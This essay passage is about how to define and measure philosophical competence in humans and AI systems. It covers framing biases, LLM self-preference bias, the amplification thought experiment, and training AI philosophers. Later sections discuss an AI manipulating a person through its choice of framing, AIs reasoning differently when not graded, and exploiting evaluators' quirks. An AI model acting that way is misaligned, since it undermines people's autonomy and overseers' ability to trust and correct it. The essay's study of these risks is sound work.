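Order changed the average rating of Switch by 0.62 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. It changed the ratings of Push and Drop less, by 0.18 and 0.31. The first three rows of the table combine philosophers and others, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no clear difference between them. The effect looks larger among ethics professors than among other philosophers, but that difference could be due to chance.

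The study also tested framing by describing the same options in different words. In one version, a disease threatens to kill 800 people, and participants choose between a program that will certainly save 200 of them and a riskier one that has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the riskier program when the wording gave the number of people who would "die", and 32% chose it when the wording gave the number who would "be saved". The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

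Half the participants were told to reflect, to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other ways of describing each case. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants, with a median of 98 seconds on the first, but this did not reduce the effects of order or framing. A minute or two is still little time for a philosopher to reflect, however. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions, or were experts on these very issues, did no better.

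Some of these shifts may not be errors. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because experts on framing should have known that the numbers were exact. The order effect is also weaker evidence of error than it seems, because people who saw Switch first rated it before seeing Push and might have wanted to change their answer afterward.

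Questions about principles are a better test, because participants answered them after seeing both cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 46% when Push did. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the order effect had disappeared.

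But philosophers who had seen Drop were more likely than those who had seen Push to say that harming someone face to face is *better* than harming them impersonally (32% vs. 22%). Non-philosophers showed no clear shift. Schwitzgebel and Cushman connect this with their earlier finding that philosophers were more likely to adjust their principles to match the judgments the experiment had influenced.

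If that pattern is real, it is a problem for reflective equilibrium. A philosopher who is good at fitting principles and judgments together could build an accidental effect of the questionnaire into her general view, where it would affect her later judgments. The evidence is too mixed to show that this usually happens.

### The expertise defense

Psychologists had already found many such effects in people without philosophical training, and some philosophers responded with the expertise defense. As Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, they argue that ordinary people's unreliable moral intuitions are no reason to doubt those of trained philosophers, just as the public's mistakes about physics don't lead anyone to doubt a physicist's judgment about it.

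The order and framing results count against this version of the defense, and so do the findings of Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*. They measured expertise by testing knowledge of the free will debate rather than relying on job titles, and found that extraversion still influenced the experts' judgments about freedom and responsibility.

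In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing influenced both groups overall. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers may have had an advantage in one case, where a man can save five swimmers by diverting a shark, which will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople answered differently depending on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, while philosophers showed no significant difference. But the laypeople's shift would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The study also found no sign that philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it, a bias that earlier researchers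 had reported.

Horvath and Wiegmann think any defense would now have to be piecemeal. Researchers might show that philosophers resist a particular bias in particular circumstances, but philosophers can't tell from the armchair which biases they resist.

A more modest defense is that philosophers are experts at arguing, whether or not their first reactions to cases are special. Some evidence supports this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Philosophers have also done well on short mathematics problems whose intuitive answer is wrong.

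Similarly, skill with concepts doesn't seem to guarantee resistance to bias. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment in which professional philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing inferences that a word normally invites but that don't fit the context. But the philosophers were just as prone as the students to a bias in which a word's most prominent meaning distorts how people understand a sentence, even though their skill at suppressing such inferences should protect them from it.

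The modest defense fits the definition of competence as error-catching better than the original defense does. The pork eater found her mistake about "harm" by testing her argument on the hermit, which didn't require unusually reliable reactions to pigs. It did require a sound reaction to the hermit, though, and arguments in ethics nearly always rely on some such judgment. If the order of the cases has distorted that judgment, the conclusion will be distorted too, even if the argument is otherwise excellent.

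Biased intuitions are also a problem for someone who rejects moral truth. In the discussion below Horvath and Wiegmann's article, a reader suggested that intuitions about cases are useful because they reveal our commitments, not because they are evidence of moral truth. The reply was that biases would still matter, because they could stop people from discovering their commitments.

### Whether skill with other people's errors carries over

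The raters in Cooper and colleagues' study judged critiques of texts that were mostly by other people, and philosophers also spend much of their time on other people's arguments. Practice at judging other people's work doesn't show that they can find their own mistakes. For example, someone who saw the trolley case Push before Switch knows how she answered, but not how she would have answered if she had seen Switch first.

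Rechecking can help. Cooper went back over most of her ratings in the 52-critique test before she saw anyone else's. Her original ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on average, and her rechecked ratings by only 0.077. This comparison slightly overstates her improvement, since her final ratings were part of that average. She also had access to the best models' ratings, but felt that they helped much less than looking again.

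For language models, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how often they correct the same error in two settings. In one, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and says that the answer is 3. In the other, Tsui inserts the wrong answer into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. A model that corrects only the user must know enough to spot the error, so ignorance can't explain why it lets its own mistake stand. Tsui calculates a "blind spot":

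blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 65%, because 28% is 65% lower than 80%. The average for 14 models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The blind spot seems to be partly a habit learned from training data. Ordinary training examples contain hardly any passages where a writer makes a mistake and then corrects it, whereas examples produced by reasoning models contain many. Tsui reduced the blind spot by 89.3% by adding "Wait" after the error. Training one model on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced it by 76.0%.

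These errors were planted, though, and most of them were mathematical. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This suggests that pretending her argument is someone else's would help a reflector catch mistakes that she overlooks because they are hers, but not those that she doesn't recognize as mistakes.

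A reflector may also judge her own work too kindly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, so Ansari and colleagues compared the place each model gave its own answer with the places the other seven gave it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did.

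All eight models favored their own answers, GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.94 places and the smallest model by 0.32. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the other models also ranked them highly, so its bias was only 0.97 places. The models didn't know who had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias shrank by 0.09 places. They suspect that models respond to features such as style or preferred kinds of evidence. If so, relabeling an answer as someone else's won't remove the bias, because the model judges the answer by the same habits that produced it.

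Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so some models may have been right to rank their own work higher than the other models did. The bias may also depend on the task, since *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that leading models favored answers from their own model family.

A model can be good at defending its reasoning without being good at finding errors in it. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), models defended their own reasoning about 200 dilemmas, and two other models judged whether the defenses met basic standards of argument. Most of the models defending their reasoning almost never failed to meet those standards. A person who could always produce an acceptable defense might be less likely to discover that she should give up her position.

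Asking others can help catch a conceptual error if they don't share it. The pork eater can show her argument to her friend, and a developer can have one company's model check the reasoning of another's. Asking others would not have helped much with the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which hardly anyone thought mistaken before Gettier.

Even a reflector who catches every conceptual error has to decide how to fix it. Once the pork eater sees that she used "harm" in two senses, she can conclude that death harms any animal that would have had a good life, or that it harms only those with plans for the future, in which case she has to look for another reason not to kill babies. Her friend might catch the same error and choose the other fix. If neither makes another mistake, both will pass the test and still disagree about eating pork.

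## Competence judged by results: safe amplification and checkable questions

We could judge whether the pork eater or her friend is the better philosopher by their results instead of their reasoning, as a hospital might judge surgeons by how many patients recover. On this definition, competence is whatever produces good results, so a reflector can be competent without being able to explain how she gets them.

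Anyone who judges competence by results has to say which results count. One proposal is to judge reflectors by what they would do with almost unlimited power, while others use their record on questions whose answers someone can check.

### The amplification test

In the 2018 post that introduced the phrase "metaphilosophical competence", zhukeepa asked readers to imagine a button. Whoever pushes it chooses one person to become a quadrillion times more powerful, through some mixture of faster thinking, greater intelligence and more resources. That person could then easily overpower the rest of the world. The test is whether they would avoid irreversible catastrophe.

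The people zhukeepa had in mind mostly care about humanity's future, but they could still go wrong in two ways. They might fall into an "epistemic pit", a badly mistaken conclusion that would take them an enormous or even infinite time to abandon. Or they might do something irreversible, such as building a superintelligent AI without appreciating the risks.

The pork eater once considered protecting only creatures able to plan for the future, but changed her mind when she thought of newborn babies. Her mistake did no harm because she had no power to impose it. If someone had pushed the button that afternoon, she might have rebuilt the world's laws around her principle before the objection occurred to her. She would also have had less reason to listen to anyone who raised it. zhukeepa suspects that humanity has avoided permanent pits only because no single ideology has ever dominated the world.

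The post treats both kinds of disaster as failures of metaphilosophical competence. A sufficiently competent person would make it a priority to work out how to arrive at true beliefs, and would do so fairly quickly. She would appreciate how hard it is to avoid terrible consequences under so much uncertainty, and would find a way of doing good that set her apart from all the people who merely believe they are doing good. The post describes these results without specifying how she would achieve them.

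A reader objected that "metaphilosophical competence" ought to mean skill at reasoning about philosophy's methods. zhukeepa admitted to using it for rationality and ordinary philosophical skill too, reasoning that anyone with enough of one would have the others. The reader doubted this, because someone might discover a procedure for doing philosophy but be too slow to carry it out, or might work out what rationality requires but feel no inclination to do it.

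The definition doesn't require good values. zhukeepa imagines a superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips and is about to build a more powerful successor. This AI should also want its successor to stay out of pits and avoid irreversible mistakes, because either could result in fewer paperclips. But it may realize this only after building a successor that doesn't care about paperclips.

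Someone who falls short of full competence might still pass by first working only on becoming more competent, though zhukeepa was unsure whether this makes sense. It might if the process took a few seconds. If it took years, she would have to deal with nuclear threats and synthetic viruses in the meantime, perhaps by taking steps she had hoped to postpone.

### How many people would pass

zhukeepa guessed that fewer than 100 living people would have a better than even chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe, and would not have been surprised if the number were zero. The world then had about 7.6 billion people, so 100 is one in 76 million. A commenter replied that the share must be above 1%, which is more than 76 million people.

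The commenter's reason was that more than 1% of people would use the power to make a few easy improvements, such as preventing nuclear war, and then let the world go on deliberating as it does now. If ordinary deliberation works, these people don't need to be good philosophers, only to have "a healthy respect for business as usual". If it doesn't work, it is hard to see why zhukeepa wanted to wait for humanity to make more philosophical progress before anyone pushed the button.

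Ordinary deliberation might work for several reasons. People who can't make philosophical progress themselves may recognize it when others do, better views may spread without anyone recognizing them as better, or each new generation may start with fewer preconceptions. The commenter thought that over 10% of people would accept one of these explanations and could use their power to act on it, for example by creating a great many new thinkers or by raising the next generation well and handing power to it.

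zhukeepa conceded some of this. Empowering the hundredth-best person would probably be better than leaving things as they are, because zhukeepa was pessimistic about how things are. But with the thousandth-best person, zhukeepa expected the world to end up in a catastrophic pit. For example, a religious leader given this power would more likely than not keep the whole world religious forever.

Another commenter thought the details mattered, such as whether the newly powerful person first heard a five-minute lecture on the dangers of making values permanent. It might also matter whether the universe's control panel had a button for finding out what one would think after more reflection, placed more prominently than the button for turning everything into one's favorite thing. zhukeepa expected most people who pressed the reflection button to get stuck in a pit without realizing it.

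The two sides therefore disagree about whether wanting good deliberation is enough to get it. The commenter thinks an empowered person would spoil it only by making an avoidable mistake, while zhukeepa thinks nearly everyone would make such a mistake and believe it was a discovery. Both relied on intuition. A third participant pointed out that ordinary deliberation has a record of working, though slowly and with reversals, whereas nobody has tried the alternative.

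The commenter's argument shows that passing the test is different from meeting the definition. A person who gives the power back within the hour might pass by showing restraint, without showing any ability to find the truth. An excellent philosopher could fail for reasons unrelated to philosophy. One participant said no one would be safe, because anyone in that position would go mad from solitude.

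Bad reasoning is also hard to separate from unusual values. Suppose an angry teenager gets the power and kills everyone, as he always said he wanted to. If he wanted this only on condition that the moon was made of green cheese, he has made a factual mistake. Otherwise, a commenter could find no reliable way to tell whether he made a mistake. That someone could have talked him out of it proves little, because people can be talked into almost anything. A lack of regret doesn't prove that he reasoned well either, since a person who rewired himself to care only about paperclips wouldn't regret it. The teenager fails the test in any case. That is sensible if the purpose is to decide whom to trust with power, but it means the test partly measures whether a person's values suit everyone else.

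Another reader asked how anyone would know whether humanity is in a pit now, since a pit feels like a correct conclusion to the people in it. To people in 1600, a visitor who argued against slavery would have seemed mistaken, and proof that later generations agreed with the visitor would have seemed like a sign of moral decline. zhukeepa answered that it would be wonderful to have sound metaphilosophical principles for telling pits from correct conclusions. But someone who already had such principles wouldn't need the amplification test to say what competence is.

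### Weak and strong competence

Nobody can run the amplification test, so a developer who wants to measure competence needs results that arrive sooner. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has distinguished two levels of philosophical competence and used the distinction to suggest where such results might come from.

*Weak* philosophical competence is the ability to reason about complex questions that have empirical answers nobody is in a position to test, but where framing the problem clearly can improve people's predictions. *Strong* philosophical competence covers every philosophical question, including metaethical questions, such as whether there are moral facts, which seem to have no empirical grounding.

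Weak competence covers questions such as how a society would change if most of its members were digital minds. Nobody can run that experiment today, but the question has a factual answer. Whether those minds would deserve the vote is a question for strong competence.

Cotton-Barratt expects AI systems to have a degree of weak competence by the time they approach strong superintelligence. Developers would have a reason to want it, since it would be useful for many tasks, and they could train for it by building small artificial settings in which they know the answer and the AI has to work it out without testing anything. For example, a developer could describe the rules of a simulated economy to several AIs, ask what will happen over a century, and then run the simulation. The developer would keep whichever training methods produced the best predictions. Nothing similar is possible for metaethics,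 because no one can build a small world and check whether it contains moral facts.

A reader pointed out that particle physics and the science of consciousness both fit the description of weak competence, and that an AI could be superhuman at both and still misjudge what people would regard as terrible. Cotton-Barratt agreed that training an AI in particular fields might not make it competent in general. But he would expect an AI to have the general ability if it did well, without any training in them, in those two fields and perhaps three more like them.

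He thinks weak competence is enough for thinking about how to make stronger AI systems roughly safe. The relevant question for him is whether the AI would do something that an informed version of the people concerned would ultimately regard as terrible, which he treats as an empirical question. He doesn't extend the claim to building an AI that could safely be put in charge. He is somewhat hopeful that weak competence will develop into strong competence, but too worried to rely on it.

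The question about informed people is not purely empirical, because someone has to decide what counts as informing them. The pork eater might come to regard different things as terrible after a year of reading world history than after a year of reading Buddhist philosophy. Even a perfect prediction of both outcomes would not settle which version of her is the informed one. Weak competence can be enough to make the predictions, but deciding which version counts as informed takes some strong competence.

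### Shulman's plan

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a plan for getting from one kind of competence to the other. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay written while visiting Forethought, Matthew Adelstein (under the pseudonym Bentham's Bulldog) calls the plan arguably the most promising way to get AI that can do philosophical reasoning.

Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or broad rules of reasoning. These constitutions might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, whether they favor intuitions about cases or about general principles, how much they favor a simple theory over one that fits the data more closely, and how they extend lessons from empirical questions to other questions. The developers would then see which constitution did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical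 science and forecasting. Finally, they would ask the best-performing AI the uncheckable questions and trust its answers.

The attraction is clearest in a case like the trolley problem, where Williamson's advice to favor simplicity doesn't specify how much to favor it. Suppose one of Shulman's AIs abandons a theory at the first clear counterexample, another tolerates a few, and a third tolerates dozens. The reflector could check their records in science and forecasting to see which policy tends to lead to true theories, then apply that policy to utilitarianism. Her evidence for the policy wouldn't depend on her moral opinion about the trolley problem.

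Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the answers of several AIs with good constitutions, so that one AI's oddities don't ruin the result. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that humanity could, at least in principle, develop AIs that can settle important moral questions correctly. Even if that fails, he thinks AIs would probably get closer to the right answers than humans do.

### The escalating ladder

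Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder", in which graders judge how well an AI reasons rather than whether its answers are right. Human philosophers would first grade AIs on their philosophical skill while developers modify the AIs to do better. Once this produces AIs a little better than the human graders, those AIs would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on. He thinks current models are somewhat worse at philosophy than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates.

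The graders are supposed to reward skill, not agreement, as the expert raters of arguments did for Cooper and colleagues. But a wild enough conclusion still counts against an AI, because an AI that decides the earth is flat has presumably made a mistake in its reasoning.

This requires graders who can recognize philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people generally can. He says it is easier to know that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of recent decades, was doing very good philosophy than to do it at Parfit's level. A reader commenting at Forethought replied that this was not at all obvious. The example also supports less than the ladder requires. Many philosophers admire Parfit's arguments but reject his conclusions, so they evidently can recognize his skill without agreeing on whether he was right.

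Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubts that this kind of recursive self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. The two also discussed whether people could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy.

The severity of the problem depends on what kind of mistakes the graders make. Suppose each generation picks the better of two candidates 90% of the time, and a wrong choice loses as much skill as a right choice gains. Twenty generations will then produce, on average, eighteen gains and two losses, for a net gain of sixteen steps, so random mistakes like these slow progress but don't stop it.

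Mistakes that graders pass on are more dangerous. Suppose the human philosophers slightly overrate arguments for tidy theories. The AIs they select will tend to share this preference, perhaps more strongly, and will choose successors who share it too. By the twentieth generation, the preference for tidiness could outweigh everything else, even though each generation gave the next an excellent grade. Ansari and colleagues found that models rank their own answers too highly, even without knowing whose they are, which makes this kind of inheritance believable.

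Starting from many places is one way to reduce the risk. A participant in another online discussion, who said they were not very competent at philosophy, suggested simulating a diverse range of civilizations, looking at their philosophical conclusions, and trying to pick out the civilizations that are especially good at philosophy. Variety would make it less likely that they all made the same mistake. But whoever picked them would still need the ability to recognize good philosophy, which the ladder already assumes.

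Greater philosophical skill might also lead to more than one moral view. Bentham's Bulldog allows that a perfect utilitarian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than a perfect follower of Kant, who held that people have duties they may not violate for the sake of a good outcome, but he thinks this is far from obvious. Some level of competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true, and he expects that some level of competence in philosophy would reveal the truth of certain moral theories, or at least allow as much moral progress as is possible. But biologists could also find their mistakes by checking their ideas against fossils, breeding experiments and, later, DNA.

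### From checkable questions to the rest

The amplification test does not use checkable questions, but a developer would probably need them to predict who would pass it. Cotton-Barratt's hopes for strong competence and Shulman's plan both depend on ability carrying over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer builds 100 AIs, measures their ability on checkable questions exactly, and picks the best one. Assume that ability on checkable questions and ability on uncheckable ones each follow a bell curve, with a correlation between −1 and 1. The table gives the winner's expected ability on *uncheckable* questions, in standard deviations above the average AI. An AI two standard deviations above average would be better than about 98% of them.

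| Correlation between the two abilities | Best of 100 AIs | Best of 10,000 AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

If the correlation is high, the plan works very well. If it is low, building a hundred times as many AIs hardly helps. If it is negative, the competition selects AIs that are worse than average at philosophy. Nobody can measure the correlation directly, because that would require knowing the right answers to the uncheckable questions.

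Bentham's Bulldog argues from the human case that it is probably not low. People evolved intelligence because it helped them reproduce, and their philosophical ability was a by-product. Yet they know many things they can't check, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. He thinks philosophers also know some less obvious things, such as that the best population is not simply the one with the highest average happiness.

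A reader at Forethought disputed the example of the stars. People are confident that those stars exist because a precise and well-tested theory of physics implies that the edge of the visible universe depends only on where the observer is, and they didn't learn this from philosophers. If the reader is right, the example shows weak competence, since it extends an empirical theory a little beyond what people can observe. The reader thought that moral progress also comes from experience of the world. The claim about average happiness is a better example of strong competence, but a skeptic about philosophical knowledge would not accept that anyone knows it.

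In an earlier discussion of the question with Dai, Shulman expected aligned AI to strengthen the error-correcting processes of science and prediction markets. He thought AIs could run these processes far more cheaply and in parallel, using cross-examination and test sets, on philosophical as well as scientific questions. Dai found it suspicious that the same methods would work equally well in both fields, since people understand the nature of science much better than that of philosophy.

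Someone suggested to Dai that intelligence and careful thinking might explain why Dai was good at both philosophy and technical work. Dai answered that cryptographers have to be highly intelligent and careful, but that most of them are not particularly good philosophers. If so, the correlation between technical and philosophical ability is modest even among humans. This is weak evidence, however, because cryptographers may have spent little time on philosophy, and Dai had no set of known correct answers for judging who was good at it.

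Research on language models is mildly discouraging too. Cooper and colleagues found that extended reasoning, which developers train mainly on checkable problems, made little difference to how well models rated philosophical critiques. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Moorhouse and Dai discuss the larger worry that the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

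Checkable questions may also be an unrepresentative sample of philosophical questions. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposes that philosophy is what people do when they have no established method. If so, a question usually becomes checkable once somebody has found a method for it. A competition on checkable questions would then mostly test AIs on the kind of problem philosophers no longer need to work on.

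The best policy can differ between fields even when the underlying skill is the same, so an AI that does well in one field may be a poor guide in another. Suppose an AI abandons a theory at the first counterexample. In a science where only one observation in 1,000 is wrong, a true theory tested on 20 cases will meet a false counterexample about 2% of the time, so the policy is safe. If one moral judgment in ten is wrong, a true moral theory tested on 20 cases will meet at least one false counterexample about 88% of the time, and the AI will reject it.

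A better AI would adjust its policy to the reliability of the data, and developers could select for this by including fields with unreliable data. But the AI would then need to know how often moral judgments are wrong, and it can't estimate that by comparing them with the truth, as it can in other fields.

### What good scores leave open

A more basic difficulty for DiGiovanni's two AI copies is that excellent Brier scores can't justify the standard by which such scores count as success.

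Suppose two of Shulman's AIs tie for first place. One prefers simple theories on every subject. The other does too, except in ethics, where it follows its intuitions about cases. They give identical answers to every checkable question, so further testing can't separate them, even though only one of them would push the person off the bridge.

A developer might call the second rule arbitrary because it makes an exception for ethics. This is reasonable, but it is a philosophical judgment that doesn't follow from the scores. Someone who agrees with Dai that ethics differs from science might consider the exception the most sensible part of the rule.

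The discussion of the plan at Forethought reached much the same point. One reader suggested using careful reasoning to adjust for the differences between checkable and uncheckable fields. Someone, apparently Adelstein, replied that the AIs should also have to correctly answer philosophical questions on which people are already confident. The reader thought this dodged the question of how people should decide which answers are right. The reader argued that justifying a way of reasoning takes more than extrapolating from examples with known answers, and that people should also ask whether the AIs' basic norms are plausible in themselves.

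The proposed addition helps in some ways. It would penalize an AI that defended torturing people for fun, and few would object. But the more disputed questions the developers include, the more the winner's views will resemble those of whoever wrote the answers. Another reader predicted that a superintelligent AI would deny that there are objective moral facts, and that philosophers such as Adelstein would refuse to accept its answer. That AI would lose the competition if the developers had put the existence of moral facts on their list of confident answers. Otherwise, they would have to decide whether to believe a surprising answer from an AI with a superb record on other subjects.

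A further problem, which Bentham's Bulldog concedes, is that careful reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs more consistent with one another, so an AI that started with the wrong moral intuitions would stay wrong. A person who starts from the judgment that killing at random is morally required could, in principle, be the world's best physicist, and nothing in physics would give him a reason to reconsider.

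One reply is that the training that makes an AI superintelligent may also give it generally accurate intuitions. Human intuitions often fail because of familiar biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because we can't picture large numbers. Bentham's Bulldog expects a superintelligence to avoid this mistake. That seems right, because an AI that couldn't distinguish a thousand deaths from a million would also make bad forecasts, and training would correct it. The reply is less reassuring about intuitions that affect only moral questions. An AI that thinks insects' pain doesn't matter can predict their behavior just as well as one that thinks it does, so training on predictions wouldn't favor either view.

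An AI might also lack something that people need to have the right intuitions. If it can't feel pain, perhaps it can't see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs learn from human writing and will probably pick up many human intuitions. Current models, for example, already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. If learning from human writing isn't enough, he proposes building conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. But AIs that pick up human intuitions would pick up the bad ones too, and the plan was attractive largely because it promised to rely less on human opinion.

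He also argues that if the competition can't make AIs good at philosophy, it is hard to see what could assure anyone that they are. A developer can accept this and still use the results, but only to eliminate candidates. An AI that ignores counterexamples in biology will probably ignore them in ethics too, so a bad record is a good reason to distrust it. But the pork eater would still be left with several AIs that forecast elections and prove theorems equally well and give her different answers about insects.

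## Competence as philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection

In a January 2026 essay, Carlsmith calls philosophy "human-like" if humans would endorse it on reflection, whether or not it is also correct in some absolute sense. On this definition, a competent AI does human-like philosophy well. If several AIs tie on every checkable question, the pork eater could ask which of them reasons about insects in a way that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and his employer, Anthropic, did not review it.

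The definition doesn't require an AI to copy how people reason now. The pork eater may amend her principles whenever they become inconvenient, and be ashamed once she notices. An AI that reasoned the same way would imitate her without doing philosophy she would endorse.

### Why "human-like" and not "correct"

Carlsmith sees philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, and he doubts that there is always a single correct way to do so. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Even people who start with the same values might refine them in different ways and reach different verdicts.

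The pork eater had this problem with "harm". She could say that death harms any animal that would have had a good life, or only those with plans for the future. Both definitions fit what she had meant by the word until then, and perhaps nothing makes either right. She would still object if an AI with power over billions of pigs chose between the definitions by tossing a coin, or by an argument that only AIs found compelling. Carlsmith thinks people can care about extending a concept in their own way just because it is theirs, even if they can't say what that way is.

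If he is right, teaching an AI philosophy may be more like raising a child in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics, where any rational species might settle on similar practices. Ethics is the clearest case, but he expects the point to apply to other concepts when science changes people's picture of the world. For example, people went on calling tables solid after physicists found that atoms are mostly empty space. Equally intelligent beings might have concluded that nothing is solid, and it is hard to say that either group would be mistaken.

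Carlsmith doesn't think an AI's philosophy has to match human philosophy perfectly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the previous essay in his series, makes a similar argument about motives, which need not be especially human as long as they produce safe behavior whenever the AI has a chance to do something dangerous. An AI might value "schmonesty", which largely overlaps with honesty, and extend it by "schmilosophy", and still be honest in every case that matters. It would also meet fewer strange cases if it treated honesty as a limit on its behavior rather than something to maximize. But philosophy tends to matter most in strange cases, where a small difference in concept or method can change the verdict.

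### Manipulation

Carlsmith is concerned about philosophical mistakes that would send humanity permanently down the wrong path, and his main example is manipulation. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, yet philosophers have no well-developed account of what manipulation is. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case. Other questions are easier or matter less. People don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everybody, and they can disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or misjudge everyday questions of honesty, without ruining the future.

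Suppose the pork eater asks a very capable AI whether she should go back to eating pork. The AI can predict that she will give up pork for good if it starts by describing a slaughterhouse, and go back to eating it if it starts with her grandmother's cooking. Everything it would tell her is true and relevant. A friend who couldn't foresee the effect could just start talking, but the AI knows that its opening sentence will decide what she concludes. People developed their idea of manipulation for parents, teachers and advertisers, who are far less able to predict and control others.

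The AI often can't solve the problem by asking her what she would consider manipulative, because there may be no time or she may be unable to understand the question. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence considering a strange interaction with a million bots through a complicated data structure. It could not explain this interaction to any human.

Even when a person would understand an AI's plan, the AI may know that she will approve the plan if it is described one way and refuse if it is described another. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that such changes of wording strongly influence even philosophers. The AI could ask her both ways, but if her answers differed, it would have to decide which one to respect, and that is the kind of decision it was consulting her about.

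Carlsmith would leave some delicate questions, such as how to settle space, until AIs can help people become much better at handling them. He worries that questions about manipulation can't wait, because the AIs giving that help could already manipulate the people they worked with. He thinks honesty may raise similar problems. Mistakes in decision theory could also be catastrophic if they led AIs to handle conflicts and negotiations badly.

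### Capability and disposition

Carlsmith distinguishes *capability*, being good at the philosophy humans would endorse, from *disposition*, actually doing philosophy in that way. An AI might be able to do human-like philosophy and still not do it, just as a good defense lawyer can work out how the prosecutor will argue without being inclined to argue that way herself.

He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default. An AI that is better than humans at everything is, by definition, better at human-like philosophy too, and will know how humans would extend a concept such as manipulation. The timing might still matter a great deal, because researchers will use weaker systems for safety work before then. Others are less confident. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion put the chance that competence arrives by default at 30% or 40%, even assuming that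 developers succeed in making a superintelligence try to do what they intend. The participant counted an AI as competent if it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy.

Carlsmith thinks disposition is the harder part. He regards it mostly as one case of the general difficulty of getting AIs to do their best on work that people can't easily check. But philosophy may be harder than other such work. Intelligent aliens would probably arrive at ways of arguing that a new machine is safe that are similar to ours, because the machine either is safe or isn't. Training on other subjects may therefore teach an AI to make good safety arguments without giving it any tendency to apply "harm" to new cases as humans would. Developers can also practice on older or shorter-range forecasts before relying on an AI's long-range ones, whereas ethics has no old questions whose answers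 are now known.

He first proposes that developers train an AI on examples of excellent human reasoning. He is more interested in people dealing with real cases than in academic papers. One example might be a nurse deciding mid-conversation how hard she may press a frightened patient to accept treatment. He would also develop related skills in the AI, including logic, legal analysis, calibrated forecasting and a feeling for literature. Expert philosophers would then grade reasoning that they could not have produced themselves. When they could no longer judge it unaided, they would need help from AI or other techniques, an approach researchers call *scalable oversight*.

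An AI that earns good grades may reason differently when nobody is grading it. Carlsmith suggests that researchers observe AIs as they reflect on their ethical principles, and perhaps modify themselves, inside a secure environment. Tools for examining a model's internal workings might also help researchers judge how it reasons without relying on its conclusions.

In Drucker and Mahowald's counterexample game, Claude Opus 4.5 was much more lenient than the human judges. On Carlsmith's definition, this difference counts against the model regardless of who was right, provided that the humans would stand by their verdicts on reflection. But the humans often disagreed with each other, so a model could match one judge exactly and still differ from the others.

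A reader of Carlsmith's essay worried that AIs trained on human examples would get stuck in the same deadlocks as human philosophers. The definition allows for better philosophy than humans have managed, because it counts whatever they *would* endorse on reflection. But the available examples mainly show what humans have endorsed so far.

### Poor feedback and rival traditions

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai objected that it says too little about the difficulties. Dai argues that human grading is slow and expensive, and that there is nothing trustworthy to check it against. Dai also thinks it unsafe to let a superhuman AI optimize for human approval, which again raises the worry about arguments that exploit an evaluator's quirks. Dai finds scalable oversight underwhelming so far and expects it to face special difficulties in philosophy. Dai adds that an AI might seem good at philosophy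 while lacking some important part of that ability.

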